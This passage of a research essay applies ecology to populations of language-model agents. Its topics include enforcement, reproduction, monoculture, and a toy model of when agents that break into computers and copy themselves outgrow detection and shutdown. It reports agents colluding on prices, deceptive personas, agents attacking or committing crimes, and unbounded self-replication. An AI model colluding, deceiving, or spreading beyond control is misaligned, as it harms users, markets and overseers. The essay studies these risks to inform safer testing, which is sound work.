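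The result fits the view that other agents are the main check, but the experiment favoured it in two ways. Agents gave up nothing to punish others, whereas real monitoring costs money, and agents may stop punishing if it makes them poorer. The researchers also chose settings close to the boundary between cooperation and collapse, so that how the village governed itself would visibly affect the outcome. The lake might survive without any punishment if it regrew much faster, or be lost despite punishment if it regrew much more slowly.

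The same study also includes runs with language models. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind current ones. Each agent received a written description of the village and chose its effort, whom to punish, if anyone, and which proposed policy to vote for. In these runs, the researchers removed the chance to learn from more successful neighbours and the shared policy that the group voted on, but they left punishment in place.

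When both the vote and learning from successful neighbours were removed, villages survived for an average of 16.2 rounds, against 21.0 in the comparison runs. They lasted 17.6 rounds with only the learning and 27.1 with only the vote. Villages with only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds if the agents had started with selfish instructions. Learning may therefore have done harm in selfish villages, where the neighbour doing best was often the one overfishing. GPT-4o benefited much less from voting alone than the other models did (16.7 rounds against 32.3).

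These survival times can reflect underuse as well as overuse, because a run ended when the stock collapsed or when the first agent starved. Some villages with altruistic instructions starved because they fished too little.

### When punishment helps and when it doesn't

The human evidence for punishment comes largely from public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gave language models a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Paying in one token therefore costs the giver 0.6 tokens but gives the group 1.6, so keeping tokens is the equivalent of overfishing.

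In some games, players could punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each point of punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised the average contribution in the last round from about 3 tokens to about 15. With language models, it lowered the contribution at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

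Part of the reason is that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge does not explain this, because agents that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. The largest model punished low contributors more, and its contributions fell by only half a token. The models also had less room to improve than people did, because without punishment they were still contributing between 8 and 16 tokens at the end.

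Teo tested only one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. When the program that read their answers couldn't interpret one, it recorded no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The result is good evidence that a punishment rule can fail when agents use it badly, but weak evidence about more capable agents.

Enforcement does affect cooperation in at least one larger model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of up to nine copies, with every copy rewarded for the group's result. In their experiments on collective action, cooperation did not improve uniformly. It varied with the incentives and enforcement in each situation, so training agents on a shared reward doesn't seem to make enforcement irrelevant.

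Sanctions can also leave a group worse off. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which one of five players was a leader who could fine the others, and the fines went to nobody. If each token in the pot returns 0.5 to all five players, contributing one token makes the group 1.5 tokens richer, while a fine of one token makes it one token poorer. A fine therefore makes up for the group's loss only if each token fined brings in at least two-thirds of a token in extra contributions. When the pot returns only 0.3 to each player, each token fined has to bring in at least two.

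Leaders running on Claude Haiku 5.5 set fines badly enough to erode the gains from cooperation. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were more lenient with players who contributed little but offered them bribes, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. Removing leaders like these might reduce a group's earnings less than its operator feared, and could even increase them, depending on how effective the threat of fines had been.

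*Internal vs. External* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents would take over a monitor's work if an operator removed it. In 30 runs, language-model agents discussed what rules their society should have. They proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to administer. They never proposed that an agent should give up something of its own to punish another, although a separate search that evolved rules did find punishment of that kind. Agents that expect an outside enforcer may be poorly prepared to enforce rules themselves once it is removed.

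### Letting agents make binding rules

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, compared fishing villages that could pass binding laws with villages that could only talk. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. After each harvest, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. In the villages with laws, agents wrote them as short computer programs, and the simulation ran any law that won a majority. Rehm ran each of eight language models five times in every version.

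When the lake could hold 100 fish, it could supply 50 a round, well above the 35 that the agents needed. The village survived with nobody starving in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% without them. The difference is large, but with only 40 runs on each side, it is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. The study's overshoot score was nearly the same with laws (19.8) as without (20.8), so the laws may have helped in some way other than preventing overuse, such as by moving fish from richer agents to poorer ones.

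When fish were scarce, supply mattered more than laws, as in the bottom-up view of animal populations. In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56, enough for only 28 fish a round. No village without laws avoided starvation, and only one of the 40 with laws did. Giving the village a reserve of 100 units at the start raised its success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, although the agents still had to pass a law to share it out.

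In the harshest version, 28 fish are exactly enough for four agents, so the village could have lasted by losing one member. The agents understood this well enough to draft laws for removing one, but across all the ordinary runs they passed only 1.6% of the removal laws whose preview named the agent who would go. When Rehm let the models reason at length before proposing and voting, 11 of 40 villages survived the harshest version without starvation, all by reducing their membership. An agent population may thus be very bad at limiting its own size even if it can limit how much each member takes.

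### Competing for capacity that renews itself

Agents can overload some shared resources but not exhaust them. A server that is too busy now, for example, can work normally an hour later. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

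An agent that asked less often would presumably have lost its place to those that kept asking. This resembles a contest in which each competitor spends more because the others do, and most of the spending is wasted. Rivalry caused the overload, so removing the rivals should have ended it, because a lone agent has no reason to ask 30 times a second for a place no other agent is seeking. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on a protocol might also solve the problem, depending on their instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. A limit on requests would be simpler and would not depend on the agents' cooperation.

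In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a similar problem with seven agents, each using a small language model, and a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, an agent saw how many agents had recently tried to use the resource, and its model predicted how many would try next. Some agents tended to act on the prediction, trying when they expected room, while others tended to do the opposite. The system overloaded if more agents tried than the resource had room for.

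In the simplest version, each agent ignores the others and goes at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The more sophisticated versions use different models, let each agent learn by trial and error how closely to follow its prediction, and in one case let agents sense and join groups. The most sophisticated versions overloaded the system more often than the random one when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but hardly ever overloaded it when there was room for more.

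When the resource had room for only one agent, the version with groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents that each go with a probability of one in seven would overload it in about 26%. The rate is higher with groups because the agents split into two opposing groups of about three, with one left over. When the models predict a crowd, the group that does the opposite of its prediction goes, and three agents are too many when there is room for one, but not when there is room for four.

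This result does not favour keeping a variety of rivals where capacity is scarce, but the comparison is a little unfair. Johnson built the random agents with the right probability, so in effect their designer already knew the capacity and the number of agents, while the other agents had to respond to past demand. Under scarcity, then, a fixed rule set correctly in advance did best, which supports good design more than it supports simple agents. Johnson also reports that much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game, so the small size of the seven models probably doesn't explain the result.

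### Agents that can reproduce

Agents can run out of fish or bandwidth without their numbers changing. In a few studies, the agents decide how many of them there will be.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put. Each piece of food supplied 50 units, and an agent could use 150 to create another agent. The researchers listed these options for the agents and told them they would die without energy, but gave them no goal. To study reproduction, the researchers disabled attacks and energy sharing.

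The agents reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over the 200-step run, with few deaths. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, though some saved up considerably more first. Masumori and Ikegami tested only GPT-4o mini in this way, because unlimited growth made the other models too expensive to run.

The finding is easy to overstate because the agents had few possible actions and plenty of energy, so it isn't surprising that they often chose the action that used the most energy. Food was also abundant throughout. Logistic growth looks exponential while a population is small, so 200 steps of rapid growth can't show whether growth would have slowed as food ran short or the population would have overshot the supply.

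We can't tell from this run whether the absence of attacks caused the population to grow, because no matching run combined attacks with unlimited reproduction. When Masumori and Ikegami put attacks back, they also capped the population at 60, which may well have hidden any effect that attacks had on growth.

How strongly agents would check one another this way also seems to depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. In separate trials, two hungry agents faced each other with no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% after the researchers added a sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game. Neither of the two Claude models attacked in either version.

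### A critical population size

Agents outside a simulation could in principle reproduce by breaking into computers and starting more agents there. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) works out when such a population would die out and when it would grow rapidly. The theory includes detection and shutdown as a loss rate, so it can show what might happen if monitors were removed.

Let N be the number of agents. During the time that one attempt at adding agents takes, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because defenders find and shut them down, or because their passwords expire or their budgets run out. Suppose first that each agent works alone, succeeds with probability q, and adds κ new agents when it does. The change over one attempt is then about

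κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so whether the population grows doesn't depend on its size. It grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is less. If κ is 1 and an agent succeeds one time in ten, the population shrinks when defenders remove more than a tenth of the agents during each attempt.

Now suppose that the agents work together on a single attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success might be a security flaw that every agent can then use, so Crawley and Tanaka assume that it adds κ new agents for each existing one. With κ = 1, a success doubles the population before losses. The change becomes

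N(κp(N) − μ)

and since p(N) rises with N, a large population can grow where a small one would shrink.

To find how p(N) rises, they treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper resolves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, but it also multiplies the work by the number of branches at each step. As a result, the chance of failure falls as a power of the work done. They assume that the useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. If a single agent succeeds with probability p₁, then

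1 − p(N) = (1 − p₁) × N^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. If β is 0.25, for example, 16 agents fail half as often as a single agent.

The population neither grows nor shrinks when κp(N) = μ. Putting this into the last equation and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = ((1 − p₁)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

With p₁ = 0.1, β = 0.25 and κ = 1, the critical size is (0.9/0.3)⁴ = 81 at a loss rate of 0.7, 1.8⁴ (about 10.5) at 0.5, and about 2.7 at 0.3. At the lowest rate, three agents would be enough to start a population that grows.

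Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. The threshold makes removing a check much more dangerous than the predator–prey equations suggest. In those equations, prey without predators grow smoothly to a higher level, whereas with a threshold, a modest cut in the loss rate can make a population that was dying out grow.

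For example, 50 agents facing a loss rate of 0.7 succeed with probability 0.66, so their number shrinks by about 4% per attempt. If defenders relax and the loss rate falls to 0.5, the same 50 agents grow by about 16% per attempt. They pass 81 within three attempts, after which restoring the loss rate to 0.7 no longer stops their growth. Once there are 10,000, defenders would have to remove more than 91% of them during each attempt to stop it. Reintroducing wolves to Yellowstone similarly did not reverse every change that occurred in their absence, but with agents the time available to restore the check could be very short.

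These numbers depend heavily on β, which is poorly known. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their estimates range from 0.11 to 0.33 for difficult web searches, so 0.25 is plausible, but only from 0.025 to 0.069 for writing working exploits of known software flaws. The second task is much closer to what the theory describes. With a loss rate of 0.5, the critical size is 10.5 when β is 0.25, about 5,000 when it is 0.069, and about 20 million when it is 0.035, near the middle of the estimates for exploits. Each estimate is based on just three group sizes, and neither test asked agents to spread to new computers.

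Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model. It puts no limit on resources such as stolen passwords and vulnerable computers, so a population above the threshold grows forever. A real population would eventually reach a carrying capacity, but the theory can't show whether it would overshoot. The loss rate also stays the same at every population size, although a larger population might be easier to notice.

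The threshold can change or disappear if larger populations stop getting more done by collaborating. If all the agents have to share one communication channel, the work they can do together levels off, and β is also low, then no population is large enough to grow. If crowding reduces the total work, there can be an upper threshold as well as a lower one. In one of the paper's examples, populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow, while smaller and larger ones shrink. This kind of crowding has happened in practice, when Cursor's twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

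The theory does give a good reason not to rely on tests of small groups. In another example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, need a 20% success rate for their population to grow, and have a β of 0.035. A laboratory that tested them would see the population decline and might conclude that the agents were safe, but a population of about 463 of the same agents would be large enough to grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and estimate the threshold again for each new model. The cybersecurity results they could find covered at most 16 agents, while OpenAI had already used 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem.

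## Whether removing rivals makes agents more alike

A population can stay the same size while one strategy replaces all the others, so experiments on growth and overuse don't show whether the variety of strategies changes. Removing a rival could reduce variety if the rival was holding back a strategy that would otherwise take over. But agents may also be alike because many run on the same model or on models with similar training.

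### When success depends on who else is there

In the earlier example with strict and loose agents, the loose ones always left 10% more copies. Usually, though, how well a strategy does depends on what the others are doing. The replicator equation, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker, describes selection of this kind. If x is the share of the population that uses a strategy, f is what that strategy earns on average against the current population, and f̄ is the average across all strategies, then

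dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

A strategy spreads if it earns more than average and becomes rarer if it earns less. This can happen because operators copy the agents that earn most, or because agents imitate their richer neighbours, as in Gupta and colleagues' fishing villages.

Rock, paper, scissors is the standard example. Let a win earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of agents that always play rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. Every win is somebody else's loss, so f̄ is always zero, and the equations are

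dr/dt = r(s − p)

dp/dt = p(r − s)

ds/dt = s(p − r)

If rock becomes common, paper spreads. That helps scissors, which in turn helps rock, so the three shares cycle. The growth rates in brackets add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes, and no strategy can die out.

Now remove scissors. With s = 0 and r = 1 − p, the second equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation with a carrying capacity of 1, so paper grows until it has the whole population. If rock and paper start with half each, paper has 99.3% after five units of time. Variety, V, falls from 0.67 to 0.5 when scissors is removed. It then falls to 0.01 as paper displaces rock, and only this second fall is a change among the remaining agents.

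Once scissors is gone, paper wins because scissors had been holding it back, much as mussels took over after Paine removed the starfish. But if rock and paper each did better when rare, they would settle into a mixture and both survive.

### Three strains of bacteria

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2002) tested a loop of this kind with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In Stanford News Service's account, *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods*, one strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. A resistant strain survives because it has an altered molecule on its surface, but the normal molecule also lets in nutrients, so the sensitive strain grows faster than the resistant one. The resistant strain grows faster than the toxin producers, which are slowed by carrying the machinery to make the toxin.

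All three strains survived on plates that the researchers left unmixed, where patches of each strain displaced one another across the surface. In a shaken flask, or on plates where the researchers mixed the bacteria at each transfer, only the resistant strain survived. The producers killed the sensitive bacteria, and the resistant bacteria then outgrew the producers. The loss of the sensitive strain led to a single winner, the resistant strain that it used to displace, though Kerr's team did not remove a strain themselves.

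The equation wrongly predicts that three well-mixed strategies will cycle forever. It assumes an infinitely large population, in which a strategy's share can become tiny without reaching zero, and payoffs that balance more neatly than real ones are likely to. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, gives another reason the prediction fails. When toxin producers are rare in a mixed environment, other strains share the benefit of the killing, but only the producers bear the burden of it. On a plate, a producer kills its neighbours and takes the empty space.

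This suggests that variety among agents depends on which agents can interact. A marketplace in which any agent can deal with any other resembles the flask, while companies that run their agents on separate codebases are more like patches on a plate. Connecting separate populations might therefore reduce variety even if nobody removes a rival.

### Neutral, benevolent and deceptive agents

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, applied the replicator equation to agents running on the language model Gemma 3 12B. They gave the agents three personas. A neutral agent aimed only to maximize its payoff, a benevolent one would not deceive or exploit its opponent, and a deceptive one tried to mislead its opponent for its own benefit.

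The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The researchers reversed one choice in ten at random, so that an agent could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Each pair of personas played 30 games of 30 rounds, and the players could exchange short messages in 15 of them.

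This is what each persona earned per round, on average, against each of the others:

| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The paper does not state that these payoffs come from the games with messages, but they fit its results for those games. Deceptive agents earn the least against every opponent, so selection eliminates them without help from an operator. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners soon stopped cooperating with them.

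To see what the deceptive agents do to the other two personas, subtract the neutral row from the benevolent row. Benevolent agents earn 0.01 more than neutral ones against neutral opponents, 0.13 more against deceptive ones and 0.06 more against benevolent ones. If n, d and b are the shares of the three personas, the ratio of benevolent to neutral agents therefore grows at a rate of

0.01n + 0.13d + 0.06b

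When each persona makes up a third of the population, the rate is 0.067. If an operator removes the deceptive agents, the other two personas each make up half and the rate drops to 0.035. So removing the deceptive agents roughly halves the selection between the other two, whereas removing scissors allowed paper to eliminate rock.

Removing the deceptive agents at the start has little effect on the final outcome, because they disappear quickly anyway. When the equation is solved from equal shares, the deceptive agents fall below 5% within six units of time. Benevolent agents make up 90% of the non-deceptive population after about 45 units, compared with 48 if the operator removes the deceptive agents at the start. With these payoffs, if new deceptive agents kept arriving so that they always made up a third of the population, the other agents would become alike sooner, with benevolent agents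 reaching 90% of them after only 30 units.

This uniformity would not make the agents better off. Two benevolent agents paired with each other earn 1.90 each per round, while two neutral ones earn 2.33. Benevolent agents still spread because they earn slightly more than neutral agents against every opponent.

The differences are small and come from few games, so the predictions are uncertain. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, a wholly benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples. Without messages, a wholly neutral population was stable in 86% and a wholly deceptive one in 26%. Some resamples had more than one stable outcome. In those, the starting share of each persona determines which one wins, so removing the deceptive agents early could change the winner. The researchers also calculated what selection would do from the measured payoffs, rather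 than having agents replace one another.

Deception worked much better in a second game, in which four agents could either harvest apples or clean up the pollution that stops apples from growing. When the agents could exchange messages, a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the benevolent agents earned 1.38 each. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79, while the deceptive agents earned 3.32 each. The benevolent agents could not stop cleaning up for the deceptive ones without losing their own apples. The deceptive persona would probably take over in this game, so removing it early might preserve variety among the others.

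### Competitors that profit from being different

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, gives a more general reason to expect agents to become alike when they lose rivals. In Raghavan's model, several producers use an AI tool to make content, and a producer earns less if others make the same thing. The central theorem states that adding producers makes the equilibrium more diverse. (In an equilibrium, no producer can do better by changing its strategy alone.)

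Suppose popular content is worth 5 and niche content is worth 2, and producers who make the same kind split its value equally. Two producers will both make popular content, because half of 5 is more than 2. With three producers, each makes popular content 91% of the time, and with ten, 72% of the time. Going from ten producers to three lowers V, the chance that two producers make different kinds, from 0.40 to 0.16. Losing one more lowers it to zero.

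Rivals lead producers to vary their work only if similarity hurts the producers and they respond to that harm. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. If other teachers' problems don't affect them, they have no reason to vary their own, however many other teachers there are. Raghavan's predictions held when six small language models played Scattergories, a word game in which only unusual answers score well.

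Learning systems can also divide up work without being directly rewarded for it. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) had learners compete on tasks such as forecasting weather and trading cryptocurrency. The learners still specialized in different conditions, though less strongly, after Li removed a bonus for keeping to a niche.

However, language-model agents do not always respond well to a reason to differ. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another participant, or for differing from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

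| Incentive | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The chance that two answers match is one minus V, so these figures also measure variety. When nothing depended on whether answers matched, copies of one model were about four times as likely to agree as people were, and that gap must come from the models themselves. Incentives also had a large effect. If rivals are what makes similarity a disadvantage, the change from 27% to 58% is a rough guide to what removing them might do.

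The measured effect of an incentive to differ is probably an overestimate, because only the models with that incentive were told to think thoroughly. Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the version without an incentive for 14 of the models. Copies of the same model then agreed 45% of the time, compared with 26% when those models had a reason to differ. The models also answered each question separately, so none of them had a rival and then lost it.

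The models could have differed more than they did. When the researchers asked them to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model gave the same answer only 12% of the time. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when the instructions rewarded different answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better.

The paper also shows how this could matter to employers. Suppose that half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms use agents to choose among them. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads reference letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both agents read the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and the figure is 69%.

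### How alike are different models?

An operator can mix models from several companies instead of running copies of one. In Ballestero's experiment, this greatly reduced agreement, but models from different developers still agreed more often than people did.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similarities in longer answers too. They gave the same 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a phone case, to more than 70 models. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word.

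These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be anyway. Any two descriptions of a phone case, for example, will share a subject and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar answers to the same request were when they expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 70 to 72%, so much of the apparent likeness comes from answering the same request.

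The models' answers are still somewhat alike. Jiang's pairs of answers passed a threshold of 80% similarity two to three times as often as Schaeffer's pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They chose this topic because Jiang and colleagues had featured it, and it was one of the least varied of the twelve they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, so we can't tell how much more alike the models are than human writers. Schaeffer's team also found that changing the prompt, which an operator can do without training a new model, reliably increased variety.

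The same difficulty affects evidence about errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

A high correlation is not enough to show shared training, because the outcome is part of every model's error, so even unrelated forecasters can have highly correlated errors. If two forecasters independently pick random probabilities between 25% and 75%, and half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is about 0.92. Real models are better informed than this, so the comparison is not exact. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models seem to agree too much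 can change drastically with the baseline and with the choice of models and questions.

### Rivals that stop competing

Whether or not losing rivals makes agents more alike, agents that are already alike may stop behaving as rivals.

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents often made the same choices. In an early version of a project to build a game, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". V was therefore at most 0.63, compared with 0.97 if all 30 had chosen different names. In a separate experiment, each agent in a group had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to one another and chosen different projects.

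Anthropic then had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game, each with the same costs and told to maximize its own profit. Sellers in such a game have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item, charge $15, and share 120 customers equally. Each makes $200. A seller that drops its price to $14.99 gets all the customers and makes almost $599, until the others respond. Competition should therefore push prices down towards $10.

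The agents colluded. When they had a private channel, they started almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Counting rivals would have overstated the competition, because a market with eight sellers offered customers little more of it than a market with one.

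Anthropic argues that similar behaviour can cause competition to disappear. The pricing game is consistent with this, but it does not show that similarity is the cause. A public list of prices could also help very different sellers collude, and Anthropic reports no comparison with sellers running on a mix of models. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues also found that agents competing for resources or market share frequently coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, without being told to.

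Being alike does not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which reduced their earnings. Copies can also get stuck in a bad outcome when they learn. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, studies agents that share the same parameters and learn by gradual adjustment. These agents adjust in the same way, so they stay alike even if they would all gain by taking different roles.

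Suppose two delivery agents can each take one of two roads, and both get stuck if they choose the same one. If they have to follow the same rule, the best they can do is choose at random, which leaves them stuck half the time. If they could follow different rules, they would take one road each and never get stuck.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

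### A stable population with a shared weakness

*The Clone Game*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why standard measures of success can miss this kind of likeness. Economists often check whether a group is in equilibrium and measure its welfare, or total payoff. Researchers who study learning measure regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always taking the single best action. *The Clone Game* proves that a population can score perfectly on all of these measures and still be as vulnerable as possible to attack.

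Suppose 100 agents choose between two file formats, and each earns 1 if it uses the same format as the others. If they all choose format A, welfare is as high as it can be. No agent can gain by switching, so none has any regret. But an attacker who finds a malicious file that works on format A can disable all 100 agents. The same file might also get past a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents and shares their errors.

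The paper measures this risk as strategic collision, the expected rate at which an exploit that works against one agent's action also works against another's. If each exploit works against only one action, collision is the chance that two agents choose the same action, which equals one minus V.

The proposed remedy is a learning rule called Ecological Mirror Descent, or Eco-MD. It builds on a standard rule called Hedge, in which an agent multiplies its probability of taking each action by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. Hedge is close to a round-by-round version of the replicator equation, applied to one agent's choices instead of a whole population. Eco-MD adds a bonus for actions that are rare in the population and gives each agent a private niche.

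A simplified example shows what the bonus does. Suppose that A pays 1 and B pays 0.9, whatever the other agents do. Under the replicator equation, every agent ends up using A. Now give each action a bonus of 0.2 times the share of agents that don't use it. If a is the share that use A, the two actions are equally attractive when

1 + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.9 + 0.2a

This gives a = 0.75, so a quarter of the agents keep using B. Average earnings, excluding the bonus, fall from 1 to 0.975, and collision falls from 1 to 0.625. If the bonus then fades, B disappears again.

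Across six simple games, Eco-MD lowered the average success rate of attacks from 61.3% to 47.2% and collision from 0.569 to 0.430, while keeping 94% of the welfare that agents achieved under Hedge. The reduction is useful, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded, and the games were much simpler than the environments where language-model agents work.

The rarity bonus has a similar effect to the parasites in Avida, which gave rare hosts an advantage. If an attacker had been keeping agents varied in this way, removing it could reduce their variety, but the loss would not harm the agents until a new attacker arrived.

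### Separating removal from shared training

None of the studies above removed rivals from a running population of language-model agents and then measured how alike the remaining agents became. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of removing rivals from the effect of agents sharing a model. Some populations would consist of copies of one model and others of a mixture of models. Partway through, the experimenter would remove the rivals from some populations of each type and the same number of randomly chosen agents from others, because shrinking a population may reduce its variety no matter which agents are removed.

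The measurements should cover only agents that were never rivals. Suppose that V among these agents starts at 0.60 in the mixed populations. A hundred rounds later, it is 0.35 where the experimenter removed the rivals and 0.50 where the removals were random. V fell by 0.25 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so removing the rivals in particular accounts for a drop of 0.15. If the populations of copies start at 0.20 and stay there, the initial gap of 0.40 between them and the mixed populations comes from using one model, not from the removal.

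Likeness from shared training should therefore appear from the start, even among agents that have never met. The 18 identical branch names look like an example, since the agents all started at once. A simulated town where every agent runs on the same model is a poor place to test whether removing rivals makes agents more alike, because the agents may differ little to begin with.

Agents can also become alike by copying one another, which requires neither shared training nor the loss of a rival. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish failures that similar models share from a conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The experiment Öz describes, in which a thousand agents came to agree on a meaningless option, is an example of conformity. An experimenter could measure the effect of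 conformity by running some populations in which the agents still compete but cannot see one another's choices.

Another test would be to put the rivals back. If variety returned, that would be good evidence that removing them had reduced it. If variety did not return, removal could still be the cause, because in the replicator equation a strategy whose share has reached zero stays at zero. So the experimenter would also have to reintroduce the lost strategies, or give the agents a way to rediscover them.

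## Whether agent societies collapse without enforcement

A population of agents can overuse its resources or become uniform and still survive. The best-known collapse among language-model agents happened in 2026, when the company Emergence AI put agents in five simulated towns with written rules and nobody to enforce them. In two of the towns, every agent died. Other researchers later rebuilt one of those two and added enforcement, and their results suggest that the lack of enforcement was not the main cause of the deaths.

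### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns, each with ten agents, more than 40 places to go and over 120 tools, which are the actions an agent can take. Every town had the same ten characters, with the same jobs and starting resources, and each run was meant to last 15 days. Only the language model differed. In four of the towns, all the agents used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town used a mix of all four.

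Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits. It could earn credits by presenting its recent work to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. The only other way an agent could die was if the town voted to remove it. Any proposal, such as one for a new law or a new inhabitant, needed the support of 70% of the agents.

The rules banned violence, theft and arson. Each agent read in its instructions and tool descriptions that these were crimes, but the tools for committing them still worked. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that complaints had no effect and no crime led to a punishment. Agents could also vote to impose sanctions, so they could have built their own enforcement, as Ostrom's farmers and fishers did.

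| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok | 0 (within 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | No votes cast |

Crimes here are successful punches, thefts and fires. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the numbers of proposals come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent for the mixed town adds up to 237 instead of 352, but this doesn't change the order.

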